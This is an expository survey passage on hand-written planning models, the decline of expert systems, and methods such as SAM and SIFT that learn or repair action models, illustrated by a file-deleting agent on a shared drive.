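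To find the smallest repair, the program collects conflicts. In the simplest case, a conflict is a set of edits, at least one of which is necessary. The program finds the smallest selection that includes an edit from every conflict and tests it on all the plans. If a plan still gives the wrong result, the program derives new conflicts from the failure and tries again. The problem is NP-complete even when the models have no parameters and all the plans are negative, so some cases may take impractically long. Lin and colleagues introduced random errors into models from the planning competitions, and most of the repairs fixed the errors. The program also recovered every flaw they had put into two standard puzzles.

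Lin and colleagues had robots in mind. When a robot fails to pick up an object, the failure is visible and shows which step was faulty. A careless deletion from the drive gives no such signal because it succeeds, so someone has to recognise the loss and label the plan as bad.

A list of examples also can't express a rule about every possible plan, such as "no file may ever be lost." Sheng and Bercher, in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, extend the repair problem to allow such rules, written in temporal logic, the kind of notation Shrinah and Eder use. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) applies language models to the version of the repair problem that uses good and bad plans.

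Lin and colleagues' program changes only the preconditions and effects of actions, so it can't add a predicate that the model's author never thought of. Suppose neither the report nor the notes has a backup at first, and a court has ordered the company to keep the notes. The expert says backing up and then deleting the report should work, but the same steps should fail for the notes. The model has only the predicates exists and backed-up, which describe the two files identically at every step, so any edit that protects the notes also protects the report. No repair exists, so the program runs forever without returning an answer. A person has to realise that the model needs a predicate for legal holds, and then find out which files are under one.

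## Why hand-written models lost ground

People must supply everything in a hand-written model, because no program can repair one by adding a predicate that nobody has thought of. In the 1980s companies paid for this work on a large scale, but by the early 1990s many had given up. Historians and former practitioners have blamed the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts, failures outside the cases the rules covered, the cost of upkeep, poor management, an overheated market, and competition from programs that learn from data. The evidence suggests that the causes varied by application. Companies often abandoned expert systems that worked, because they could not maintain them or no longer wanted them. In speech recognition and computer vision, learned systems performed better.

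### What happened to the early commercial systems

Gill (1995), in *EARLY EXPERT-SYSTEMS*, traced by telephone many of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 about a third were still thriving. Companies had abandoned the rest or let them fall into disuse, mainly because users did not accept the system, its developers left, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed. Gill found that technical performance and economics did not explain why the systems were short-lived.

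The catalogue listed systems that companies had put forward as applications. It would not have included projects that collapsed earlier, whether because the experts couldn't explain what they did or because the program was wrong too often. Gill's result therefore provides little evidence about why projects failed before that stage. Companies also replace ordinary business software, so some of the losses would have happened whatever the technology.

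Two of Gill's managerial causes are also hard to separate from the technology. Losing a developer is a staffing problem, but it does more damage if newcomers struggle to understand the rules. At DEC, engineers needed about a year and a lot of outside help before they could take over R1.

Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, give more detail on eight systems that they had helped to develop at Nokia from 1986 onwards. Six of them show how varied the outcomes were:

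| System | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | designing industrial plants | a spin-off company took it over and still sold it under another name |
| RFT | designing radio circuits | the design rules proved hard to maintain; only the graphical interface survived |
| Nokia Planner | scheduling projects | another company took it over; users mostly ignored the automatic scheduling |
| CabCon | designing cables | trial use until 1996; the rules could not produce enough kinds of cable |
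| DXCON | configuring telephone exchanges | configured several hundred deliveries; ended around 1997 as that business shrank |
| MATIAS | deciding on farm loans | a Finnish bank put it into production, despite trouble maintaining its rules |

DXCON fits Gill's explanation well, since Nokia dropped it when the company's priorities changed. RFT and CabCon don't fit it, because their rules were too inflexible for the work. RFT's prototype had been fairly easy to build, but its rules were difficult to update. Nurminen and colleagues chose the most influential and widely used of their own applications, so less successful ones may have had technical problems more often.

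### Knowledge that experts could not state

To build an expert system, a knowledge engineer interviewed an expert, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the expert about the mistakes. R1's experts, for example, noticed what they had left out only when they saw the program's output. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar (2023) calls the difficulty of this process the knowledge engineering bottleneck and says a collaboration could take years or even decades.

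Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who did fieldwork among knowledge engineers, thought the engineers' assumptions contributed to the problem. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe reports that they used the word "work" very selectively and studied their experts' work just as selectively. The knowledge base therefore left out part of what the expert did, and the system failed in real situations. The engineers tended to treat knowledge as something an individual expert has and can put into words, whereas social scientists are more likely to see much of it as tacit, acquired through practice and shared by a group.

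In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Roy agrees that the two conceptions contrast sharply but finds Forsythe's focus on the engineers too narrow. Any notation for knowledge commits its users to a view of what exists and how to reason about it, which biases what they record. If so, better interviews would have helped only as far as the notation allowed. A STRIPS model, for example, cannot represent an expert's remark that a step "usually" works.

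Fieldwork can show how such gaps arise, but not how many projects they ruined. The findings fit earlier cases, such as the unexplained age limit in MYCIN's rules about alcoholism.

Doug Lenat's Cyc project tried to encode everyday knowledge by hand on a huge scale. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that Lenat expected to need about 2,000 person-years to encode an encyclopedia's worth, after which the program would learn the rest by reading. Cyc grew to 30 million rules, but keeping it all in a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible, and the larger vision did not materialise. A private company was still developing and licensing Cyc decades later, so the effort produced something of value, but it did not remove the bottleneck of encoding knowledge by hand.

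### More rules, more upkeep

Critics called expert systems brittle, meaning that their results were unreliable at best when a case lay at or beyond the edge of what their rules covered (Senator 2026, *Implications for AI Research*). A human specialist facing an unfamiliar case can fall back on common sense, which the programs lacked.

The obvious remedy was to add rules for the missing cases. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford group behind the first expert systems, held that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. But MATIAS needed a few thousand rules to decide on farm loans, and XCON reached about 6,200. Each added rule made a program less brittle but gave its maintainers another rule to keep correct.

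XCON's rules changed quickly partly because DEC kept introducing new products. But Menzies (1999) concludes in *Knowledge maintenance* that a knowledge base may never stop needing changes, even when its domain is stable. The paper cites a developer's report of an expert system that always needed one more important change.

By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, compared with the 12 people it had planned for R1's first year of maintenance. Even at $200,000 each, the 59 staff would have cost less than $12 million a year, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million. Upkeep on that scale made sense for a large manufacturer with thousands of complicated orders. A firm with a smaller problem would still have needed specialists, and a shortage had driven up their wages.

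### The market for tools

Gaines's *Knowledge Science and Technology* reproduces a 1985 forecast that the AI market would grow from $719 million that year to over $4.2 billion in 1990. Gill puts the actual market at about a tenth of a predicted $4 billion. Senator describes companies that sold expert-system "shells", which were inference engines without any rules. Their customers found that most of the cost lay in acquiring the rules. Other companies sold expensive workstations designed for Lisp, then the main programming language of AI, until cheaper general-purpose computers overtook them.

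The workstation makers' failure is weak evidence against hand-written rules, which could run on the cheaper machines too. A comparison between expert systems and relational databases is more informative. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* points out that both began with bold ideas that many thought impractical, and that start-ups with close ties to universities brought both to market at about the same time. Database companies such as Oracle thrived, but most buyers of expert-system software struggled to develop the skills to use it and found that they had to hire new experts to automate expertise.

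Rules also survived under other names. According to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, businesses in the 1990s used the term "business logic" for much the same idea. Senator adds that Oracle and other database systems absorbed rule processing as a feature. Counting only products or projects labelled "expert system" therefore exaggerates the decline in the use of rules.

### Programs that learned from data

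Speech recognition allows a more direct comparison because researchers tried both approaches on it. Many believed a program needed extensive knowledge of the world to interpret language. It would have to know, for instance, that fruit flies exist and time flies do not before it could parse "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana".

*Between the Booms* describes how a group at IBM instead used large amounts of text to estimate how likely each word was to follow another. IBM had 100 million words of such text from legal documents it had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 the group's system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. That delay disappeared as computing became cheaper. By about 1992 statistical methods of parsing sentences had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream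 language research.

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *La revanche des neurones*, use citation data to trace the rivalry between symbolic and neural network researchers. They collected 65,522 publications on symbolic methods and 106,278 on neural networks, and compared how often other work cited each group over time. Symbolic publications led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural network publications were clearly ahead only from the mid-1990s.

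The symbolic camp owed its long lead partly to funding and access to computers, as well as to its results. Cardon and colleagues report that a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research money that two US military funders gave out between 1964 and 1974. This circle also had privileged access to large computers. In the 1980s, cheaper machines let researchers outside it try other methods.

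The dates also make it unlikely that neural networks drove expert systems out of business. The market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s, but neural-network researchers had little institutional support between 1995 and 2007 and often could not get papers accepted. Their most famous success came in 2012, in a competition to sort images into 1,000 categories. A computer-vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues recalled error rates of about 17% for the neural network and about 27% for its leading rivals. Those rivals combined statistical learning with image features that people had designed, so the result counts against hand-designed features more than against expert systems' rules for configuring computers.

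The citation counts are a rough guide at best. *An Investigation of AI and Expert Systems Literature* (Menzies, 1989) found "glaring problems" with using citation indexes to study a whole field. Cardon and colleagues' search terms would miss a paper that discussed only "business rules", and would find a planning paper only if it also mentioned logic or another symbolic keyword. IBM's statistical models of speech fall outside both groups, although they did as much as anything to displace hand-written rules.

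### Sutton's argument and the replies

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Researchers usually work as if the available computing power were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing gets exponentially cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical project lasts, methods that can use the extra power overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge.

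One of Sutton's examples is the chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching deeply through possible moves. Its win dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Sutton also argues that the world is endlessly complex, so people should stop building simple ideas about things such as space and objects into programs, and build in only the methods that let a program discover such ideas itself.

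This second point applies directly to domain models, which consist of simple ideas about objects. The chess example is less damaging to hand-written models. Nielsen's summary of the essay lists search as well as learning among the winning methods, and planners work by searching. A chess program can look ahead only if it has exact rules for how each move changes the board. Programmers write these rules by hand, and the rules are in effect a symbolic world model. Deep search replaced much of the human advice about which moves were good, but it still needed these rules.

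Sutton's argument is therefore stronger against a store of expert advice, such as R1's rules for choosing the next step, than against an accurate list of preconditions and effects. Chess is an easy case, though, because its rules are short, complete and fixed. For most real tasks, somebody has to work out the rules and keep them accurate.

Defenders of explicit models also argue that good predictions are not enough. Judea Pearl, who developed a way to represent uncertain knowledge as a network of probabilities, dismissed current learning methods as "just fitting a curve to data". He envisaged models in which experts defined the relationships, so that a program could justify a conclusion by citing the chain of relationships behind it. Greater accuracy does not answer this argument, because it is about explanation. Dhar, who is sympathetic to learning methods, accepts that they are less transparent.

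King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, wants to combine the two approaches. King acknowledges that statistical models replaced hand-written rules in much of chemistry and biology, but argues that an automated scientist also needs logic, causal reasoning and formal records. The main example is Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. It represented background knowledge and competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them, and updated each hypothesis's probability. Adam made new discoveries this way, so explicit models can be useful alongside statistics. Sutton could still reply that a learned system with enough computing power would eventually do the same job better.

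### Was weak validation a cause?

The survey of aerospace projects found that most developers checked their systems poorly, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason companies gave the systems up. Good validation wasn't enough to get a system adopted, since MYCIN never reached the wards despite one of the most careful evaluations of its time. It apparently wasn't necessary either. DEC used R1 for years and saved money, even though R1 had no test oracle and got several configurations in every hundred wrong. The bank used MATIAS even though the system's developers had trouble verifying and validating its rules.

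Gill's survey leaves some room for doubt, because users who rejected a system may have distrusted its answers. Weak validation also made upkeep more expensive. Without a reliable automatic check, people had to review the results of every change, and a company that could not afford this had to freeze the rules or risk new errors.

Hand-written systems were also at a disadvantage in research because they were harder to evaluate. Dhar explains that a learning program adjusts itself to reduce its error, the difference between its predictions and recorded outcomes. Measuring that error on new data shows whether one version is better than another. MYCIN's team had to recruit a panel of specialists to make a similar comparison.

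Builders of hand-written models could have made more use of recorded data. Menzies describes a program that used published measurements to test theories of how nerves and glands interact, written as networks of causes and effects. It found unnoticed errors in theories from refereed journals, using the same data that the journals had published to support them. More testing of this kind would have improved many models, but builders would still have lacked tacit knowledge and money for maintenance staff, and hand-written rules for speech would probably still have performed worse than statistical methods. For companies, the deciding factor seems to have been the cost of keeping a system useful, and for speech and vision researchers it was performance.

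### Planning, and where hand-written models survive

Classical planning, the research field that grew out of STRIPS, had no comparable commercial boom, and its early setback came sooner. Cardon and colleagues write that Shakey lost its military funding in the early 1970s. Senator lists planning among the specific problems that research funders favoured after the expert-system market collapsed. The planning competitions and the Remote Agent's flight both came in the late 1990s, and MrSPOCK later planned operations for Mars Express.

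Planning has one technical advantage over a rule base like R1's. The author describes what each action does, and the planner works out the order. Keeping the model correct is still expensive, as the Remote Agent's testers found, but a space agency can justify that because a bad plan could waste or end a costly mission.

Product configuration and business rules also remained in use. Business rules are statements of policy that a company keeps separate from the rest of its software, so that managers can read and change them. Gaines lists procedures manuals, tax codes and building codes as typical sources. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of UK organisations, found very little use of expert systems, and often only in routine roles.

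In most of these settings, people created what the model describes. Engineers designed the spacecraft and the telephone exchange, and officials wrote the loan regulations, so a modeller can consult documents or the designers instead of trying to extract an expert's intuition. Changes usually come with a new part number or an amended regulation, so somebody knows to update the model. The organisation that pays for the update also benefits from it. MATIAS still needed its thousands of rules, even though most of the knowledge was already in the bank's documents.

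An expert system at a plant of the drug company Eli Lilly is a partial exception. It monitored fermentation, a biological process that nobody designed, using the judgment of an experienced employee called Phil. Gaines quotes the company's account, in which the system took on 40 hours of Phil's work a month. Phil relied on it only after confirming that it reached the same conclusions as he did from the same data. When it detected a problem or could not assess a fermentor with confidence, it paged Phil or an assistant, so a person still handled the cases most likely to expose a gap in the rules.

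A software agent on a shared drive partly resembles both kinds of system. People designed the commands it uses and can document what they do in a manual, but no manual can list which files are under legal hold.

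## Learning action models from recorded behaviour

Action-model learning infers preconditions and effects from traces, which are records of the actions someone took, with or without the states in between. It produces action schemas that a person can read and a planner can use. If people supply the predicates and the traces show every state in full, a simple method produces a model that is right about every action it permits. Newer methods also find the predicates, and have used lists of actions alone to recover correct models of most of the standard planning puzzles they were tested on. But no model learned this way will include a harm that the traces don't record, such as the deletion of a file under legal hold.

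### From ARMS to safe learning

*Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) dates the field to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when programs such as LIVE, EXPO and OBSERVER learned STRIPS-like rules in fully observable settings. Yang, Wu and Jiang published a much-cited successor, ARMS, in 2007. ARMS turns recorded traces into weighted constraints on the possible preconditions and effects, then uses a general-purpose solver to search for the model that satisfies the constraints with the greatest total weight.

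Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, point out that ARMS is designed to find a succinct explanation of the traces, so the actions it learns may have too many preconditions or too few. Having too few is more dangerous. In their example, every action in the model has the right effects but no preconditions. Nothing in a record of successful actions contradicts this model, but a planner that used it would choose actions that fail.

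Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, wanted a method for settings where failure is unacceptable. One of their examples is a team of tiny robots delivering a drug inside a patient, which couldn't stop and make a new plan. Their method, safe action-model (SAM) learning, needs only records of successful actions. It treats each action as follows:

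1. Start by assuming that every possible fact and its negation are preconditions, and that the action has no effects.
2. For each recorded success, strike out every precondition that did not hold just before it.
3. Add every observed change to the effects.

The 2017 version treated delete(report) and delete(notes) as unrelated actions. Juba and colleagues extended the method to schemas with parameters, so a record of one deletion provides information about deleting any file.

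### Two deletions

Suppose the software on the shared drive refuses to delete a file that has no backup, but nobody has written this down. The traces record four predicates: whether a file exists, whether it has a backup, whether several people share it, and whether someone has it open. They contain two successful deletions:

| | exists | backed-up | shared | open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before delete(report) | true | true | true | false |
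| After delete(report) | false | true | true | false |
| Before delete(budget) | true | true | false | false |
| After delete(budget) | false | true | false | false |

The method starts with eight candidate preconditions, the four facts and their negations. The first deletion strikes out the four that did not hold for the report, leaving exists, backed-up, shared and not open. The second strikes out shared. In both cases the only change is that the file no longer exists, so the learned schema is:

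```
delete(f)
  preconditions:  exists(f), backed-up(f), not open(f)
  deletes:        exists(f)
  adds:           nothing
```

If the drive also lets people delete open files, "not open(f)" is unnecessary. It remains only because both files happened to be closed, and one trace of someone deleting an open file would remove it.

### Why everything the model permits is valid

Stern and Juba prove that any action the learned model permits will succeed and will have exactly the predicted result.

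The method never removes a true precondition, because each one held before every recorded success. The learned list therefore includes every true precondition, though it may include others. An action will succeed in any state that satisfies its learned list, since that state also satisfies all the true preconditions.

The predicted result is also right. Every effect in the model is a change that actually happened. The model can lack a real effect only if the fact that effect produces already held before every recorded success, and in that case the fact is one of the learned preconditions. Suppose that deleting a file also closes it. The traces don't show this, because both files were already closed. But the precondition that looked superfluous permits deletion only for closed files, where the missing effect makes no difference.

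The proof assumes that an action always has the same effects, and that the traces record every state completely and without errors. Preconditions and effects must be plain lists of facts, with no alternatives or conditional effects. Juba and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors. Their basic version also requires each parameter of an action to refer to a different object. If a two-file action is recorded only with the same file in both places, an observed change could belong to either parameter. They describe an extension for such cases, but it can produce exponentially many versions of an action.

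To provide this guarantee, the model rules out some actions that would work. In the example, it rules out deleting open files. It also rules out any action that does not appear in the traces, so a planner may report that an achievable goal is impossible. Juba and colleagues show that no other safe model that fits the same traces is less restrictive.

"Safe" here means only that plans will not fail. Suppose the drive will delete any file, but the people in the traces made backups first out of caution. The method would still list backed-up(f) as a precondition, although the drive does not require it. If someone then carelessly deletes the only copy of the notes, the command succeeds, so the method removes backed-up(f), and the "safe" model now allows an agent to do the same thing. To prevent this, someone has to recognise the loss and remove that trace before learning begins.

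### How many traces it takes

The guarantee holds however few traces there are, but with few traces the model may permit almost nothing. Juba and colleagues calculate how many are enough to make it useful. Let ε be the acceptable share of solvable problems that the learned model can't solve, and δ the acceptable risk of an unlucky set of traces. It is enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε) (2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

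traces, where N is the number of ways to fill the places in the predicates with the parameters of the actions. For the file agent, with four one-place predicates and two actions that each take one file, N is 8. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives 412 traces. Juba and colleagues get 324 for a small delivery problem with a truck and a package. The number of files or packages doesn't matter.

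The formula comes from counting models. Each of the N combinations may appear in the preconditions as a fact, as a negation or not at all, and likewise in the effects, so there are at most 3²ᴺ models. If a model would rule out more than a fraction ε of the traces people produce, the chance that m random traces all fit it is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). Multiplying this bound by the number of models and requiring the product to be at most δ gives the formula.

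The calculation assumes that future problems resemble the recorded ones. If an agent gets an unusual task, the model is more likely to forbid a necessary step. This failure is much better for an overseer than that of the chess networks, which made illegal moves most often in unusual positions.

In practice SAM needed far fewer traces. Juba and colleagues tested it on 12 domains from the planning competitions. It found the exact model from a single trace in 11 of them and from two traces in the other, a parking puzzle. FAMA, an earlier program that gives no guarantee of safety, also found the right models but needed at least as many recorded actions every time. On the largest version of a floor-painting puzzle, FAMA needed 52 actions and SAM needed 16.

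However, the researchers stopped each run when the learned model matched the real one. Someone learning a model of a company's drive has no real model to compare it with, so they can't tell when the learned model has no unnecessary preconditions left.

### Several models fit the same traces

Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, keep track of every model that fits the traces instead of choosing one. After the two deletions, the true preconditions could be any of the eight subsets of exists, backed-up and not open. The effects must include the loss of exists(f). They could also include making backed-up true, making open false, or both, since both files had a backup and were closed afterwards. The eight sets of preconditions and four sets of effects give 32 models. Some of these behave identically, so there are 18 distinct behaviours.

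More successes or failures would narrow the range. Suppose somebody tries to delete the notes, which exist and are closed but have no backup, and the attempt fails. The only candidate precondition that did not hold was backed-up(f), so it must be a real precondition. SAM can't use this information because its model already ruled out the action.

Aineto and Scala therefore describe the whole range of models by its two extremes. The cautious extreme is the SAM model. The optimistic extreme has as few preconditions as the traces allow and treats uncertain effects as possible but not guaranteed. Plans made with the optimistic model often fail, but if a goal can be reached in the real system, the model contains a plan for it.

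An overseer could also make a disaster the goal and search for a plan with the optimistic model. If no plan in that model leads to the disaster, none in the real system does either, as long as the assumptions hold. Before the drive rejects the request to delete the notes, the optimistic model allows deleting a file without a backup, so the search finds a way to lose one. After the rejection, the model no longer allows delete(f) on such a file. The overseer would then use the cautious model to approve actions and the optimistic one to look for dangers.

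Both extremes change only when the traces happen to contain an informative case. The programs in the next section can choose tests to produce such cases.

### When the traces hide part of the state

Few real records show the complete state before and after every action. *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014) presents SLAF, a method that takes a sequence of actions and partial observations and returns a logical formula describing every action model consistent with them.

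*Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) adapts SAM to this setting. Its simpler version uses a fact only when the trace shows whether it held both before and after the action. Suppose a trace shows that a file was open before its deletion, but not whether it was open afterwards. The deletion may have closed it. If the learner struck out the precondition "not open" because an open file had been deleted, the model would permit the deletion of open files without predicting that they close.

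This version needs more traces when a fact is less likely to be visible both before and after an action. If each fact is visible half the time at random, that chance is one in four, and the bound on the number of traces is four times as high as when every fact is visible. A more elaborate version combines evidence across several steps. If a fact was false before two actions and true after them, at least one of the actions must have made it true. The program passes this uncertainty to a planner that looks for plans that work in every case. In experiments on competition domains, both versions often needed fewer traces than FAMA.

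If the traces never show whether some fact is true, no safe model can permit any action, because that fact or its negation might be a precondition of every action. For example, if someone adds a predicate for legal holds but the logs never record it, the learner must forbid every deletion, while leaving the predicate out makes the learner permit deletions as if legal holds did not exist.

*Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) relaxes another assumption by allowing actions with random outcomes, such as a backup job that sometimes fails. Each action can have only a few possible sets of effects. The learned model permits an action only in states where it describes the possible outcomes accurately.

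### Finding the predicates as well

All these methods need people to supply a list of predicates, but LOCM, which Cresswell, McCluskey and West developed around 2010, needs only the recorded actions. It follows each object through the traces and builds a diagram of the states the object seems to pass through.

*Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) shows that LOCM can fail in simple cases. One of its examples can be told as an office procedure with four actions: opening a request, approval by the finance department, approval by the legal department, and a payment that uses up both approvals. Each approval closes the request, so the second department needs a new one. LOCM finds only one of the approvals, because one is enough to explain why two payments never occur in a row. The resulting model would allow a payment that only one department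 had approved.

Gösgens and colleagues wrote a program called SIFT that tests every property the actions might affect against the traces. They assume that an effect always changes something, so no action makes a fact true when it is already true. Suppose a robot picks up a package, moves to another cell, drops the package and picks it up again. A property of the package that is changed only by picking up and dropping would have changed three times, and consecutive changes must go in opposite directions. This is possible if picking up switches the property on and dropping switches it off. A property changed only by picking up would have to change in the same direction twice in a row, so SIFT rejects it.

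The test is fast, and sorting objects into types removes most candidates beforehand. In a puzzle where a robot carries balls between rooms, sorting cut the number of two-place properties to test from 16,383 to 12. SIFT learns preconditions on the same principle as SAM, by keeping every condition that held each time the action was taken.

Gösgens and colleagues prove that a suitable set of traces leads SIFT to a model equivalent to the hidden one, meaning that it accepts and rejects the same sequences of actions. There may be no general way to tell whether a given set of traces is suitable, so they tested this by experiment. They gave SIFT five random traces from each of 14 domains and checked the learned models on larger problems. It passed every check in 12 domains. The table shows some of the results, averaged over 25 runs:

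| Domain | Actions per trace | Changeable predicates in the hidden model | Properties SIFT accepted | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 25 | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| Trucks and drivers | 350 | 4 | 13 | 100% |
| Sliding tiles | 200 | 2 | 26 | 100% |
| Grid with locked doors | 10,000 | 6 | 29.7 | 0% |
| The same, with an action for locking doors again | 800 | 6 | 7 | 100% |
| Sokoban | 10,000 | 2 | 126.2 | 4% |
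| Sokoban, with an action for pulling boxes | 300 | 2 | 3 | 100% |

The successes are less surprising than they look, because the researchers set the length of the traces to roughly the minimum that gave perfect results. The two failures are more informative. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse and can't pull them back out of a corner. Random play soon gets stuck, so the traces cover little of the puzzle and over a hundred false properties survive the test. When the researchers made the moves reversible, the problem disappeared. SIFT also succeeded on the original puzzles when it was given traces that branched from shared states, which showed it which states were the same. A simulator can easily produce such traces, but a company's logs won't contain many. Irreversible actions, such as deleting a file or sending money, are also the ones an overseer most needs the model to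 get right.

The assumption that every effect changes something also fails on the shared drive, because many services back up the same file every night, whether or not it has changed. If a trace shows two backups of a file in a row, SIFT rejects every property of files that backing up might affect. In the learned model, back-up(f) would then have no effect on the file, so a backup could not be a precondition for deletion.

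### Incomplete logs and images

SIFT also requires each recorded action to name every object it affects. In a sliding-tile puzzle, the record must name the tile, the cell it leaves and the cell it enters, whereas a person would record only "up". *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) presents SYNTH, a program that recovers the missing objects. SYNTH looks for a description, such as "the cell above the blank", that picks out exactly one object in every state where the action occurred.

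The traces in their experiments left out about half of the objects but showed the states, although some runs also left out one or two redundant predicates. SYNTH learned a correct model in every domain, taking from a few seconds to 28 minutes. Here too, the researchers chose traces and puzzles large enough for it to succeed. One version of the sliding-tile puzzle needed a five-by-five board because the program learned descriptions from smaller boards that weren't valid in general.

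*Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) combines the two programs. It works out which parts of the actions and states a trace must show for the combined program to recover an equivalent model. For example, the program can learn the sliding-tile puzzle from actions that name no objects if the trace always shows the position of the blank and also shows the tiles near it. The proof assumes that the starting state can always be reached again, but in the experiments the program also learned some domains where it can't.

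Other researchers start from images. Latplan, a program by Asai and colleagues, learns from unlabelled pairs of pictures taken before and after an action. In *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces*, Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2026) describe Latplan's models as uninterpretable, because a neural network learns its own encoding of states and actions. The models are also limited to one fixed set of objects. ROSAME, an earlier program by the same three researchers, produces schemas a person can read, but someone has to provide the predicates and record which actions took place.

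The method in the 2026 paper does not need recorded actions. People still supply the predicates, the names and parameters of the actions, the list of objects, and a full description of the first and last states. One neural network predicts the state in each image, another predicts the action between two states, and ROSAME learns the schemas from both sets of predictions.

Trained this way, the system often settled on states, actions and schemas that agreed with each other but not with the puzzle. For instance, it might confuse picking a block up from the table with lifting it off another block, and such mistakes then reinforced each other. Xi and colleagues added a solver that takes a few traces, finds the nearest logically consistent interpretation and feeds it back into the training. This helped considerably in most cases, and in some puzzles the system recovered the true model without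 error. ONCOCIN's checker had a similar problem, because it could not tell a consistent set of wrong doses from a right one, but here the known first and last states provide some outside evidence.

A robot's camera may also miss something, such as a gripper that moves out of view as it picks up a block. Kikaj and colleagues designed NeSyAM for missing and obstructed images, and compared it with a version of ROSAME in six visual domains. When the images showed everything, NeSyAM found every relevant precondition and effect, but ROSAME was more accurate across all pairs of actions and predicates, including unrelated ones. When something blocked the view, NeSyAM was more consistent on the relevant pairs, but neither program was consistently better across all pairs. NeSyAM's traces include the actions and a full description of the final state, and people again provide the predicates.

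### Predicates without names

When a program finds its own predicates, it defines each one only by the actions that make it true or false. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, the combined program of 2026 produces a predicate *f₁* that becomes true of a block when the robot picks it up or unstacks it, and false when the robot puts it down or stacks it. People recognise this as "the robot is holding the block". A second predicate, *f₂*, means "on top of".

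Properties of blocks are easy to name because everyone knows how blocks behave. In the sliding-tile puzzle, SIFT accepted 26 properties where the hand-written model needed two. All 26 are valid, meaning that adding them doesn't change which sequences of moves are possible, but a reader would have to work out what each one means. SIFT also can't distinguish a property from its opposite from actions alone. The property that changes when the robot picks up or drops a package could equally be "held" or "not held". Better data would not settle the choice, because both models produce the same traces.

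Naming a learned property also adds a claim that the traces may not support. Suppose a program learns from the drive's logs that back-up(f) makes a property true, and that this property was true before every deletion. A reader would naturally call it "backed-up". But if the service discards copies after thirty days without logging it, the property stays true after the copy is gone, and "was once backed up" would be more accurate. A language model could suggest names, but a person would still have to check them against how the backup service works.

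### Harms that leave no trace

No repair program could handle the legal hold because the model had no predicate for it. SIFT finds predicates automatically, but it accepts a property only on the evidence of which actions follow which. If the drive deletes held files just as it deletes any others, the same sequences of commands occur with and without a hold, so SIFT has no evidence for the missing predicate.

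Suppose instead that the company's software enforces the hold. The log records one command when the legal department places a hold and another when it lifts the hold, and nobody can delete the file in between. SIFT could then find a property that the first command switches on and the second switches off, and learn that the file can be deleted only when that property is off. The software already prevents the harm, but the learned model could still help a planner avoid a command that would fail, or show an auditor that the restriction exists.

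Learning from images doesn't remove the difficulty. Xi and colleagues' system learns only about the predicates people supply. Latplan doesn't need people to supply predicates, but it can represent a hold only if the hold is visible in the images, and an auditor couldn't read the model it learns.

### From puzzles to working systems

The 12 domains in SAM's experiments had between three and ten predicates and between one and seven actions. The work on SIFT, SYNTH and images used similar puzzles. In the experiments on symbolic traces, a program generated error-free data from a model the researchers already had, with nobody else acting at the same time. The researchers could then compare the learned model with the original. On a company's drive, one could hold back some of the traces and check whether the learned model accepts them, but that would mostly test everyday behaviour.

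Software agents usually produce a log of commands and replies rather than a full description of each state, and other people and programs work on the same files. If the backup service deletes a file's only copy while someone is renaming the file, SAM will list the loss of the copy as an effect of renaming. When the records contain errors, according to Juba and colleagues, the best one can expect is a model that is safe with high probability. If the outcomes are also random and the error rates are unknown and differ between predicates, learning a safe model seems impossible.

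SAM removes preconditions and never restores them, so its model can become wrong when the software changes. If an update makes the drive refuse to delete shared files, the model will still lack the precondition that the file is not shared, because an old trace shows the shared report being deleted. Someone has to know about the update, discard the traces recorded before it and collect new ones.

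## Learning a readable model of an agent by questioning it

Traces show only what someone happened to do, so a model learned from them can leave an overseer unsure whether a precondition is real. An auditor with access to the agent can find out by testing it. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) describes a program that chooses questions for a "black-box" agent, one whose internal workings the auditor can't see, and builds a STRIPS-style model from the answers. It recovered correct models of ten standard planning puzzles, using between 17 and 535 questions for each. Its guarantee holds only if the answers are right, the agent stays the same and the user's predicates cover everything that affects the agent's behaviour.

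### Does deletion require a backup?

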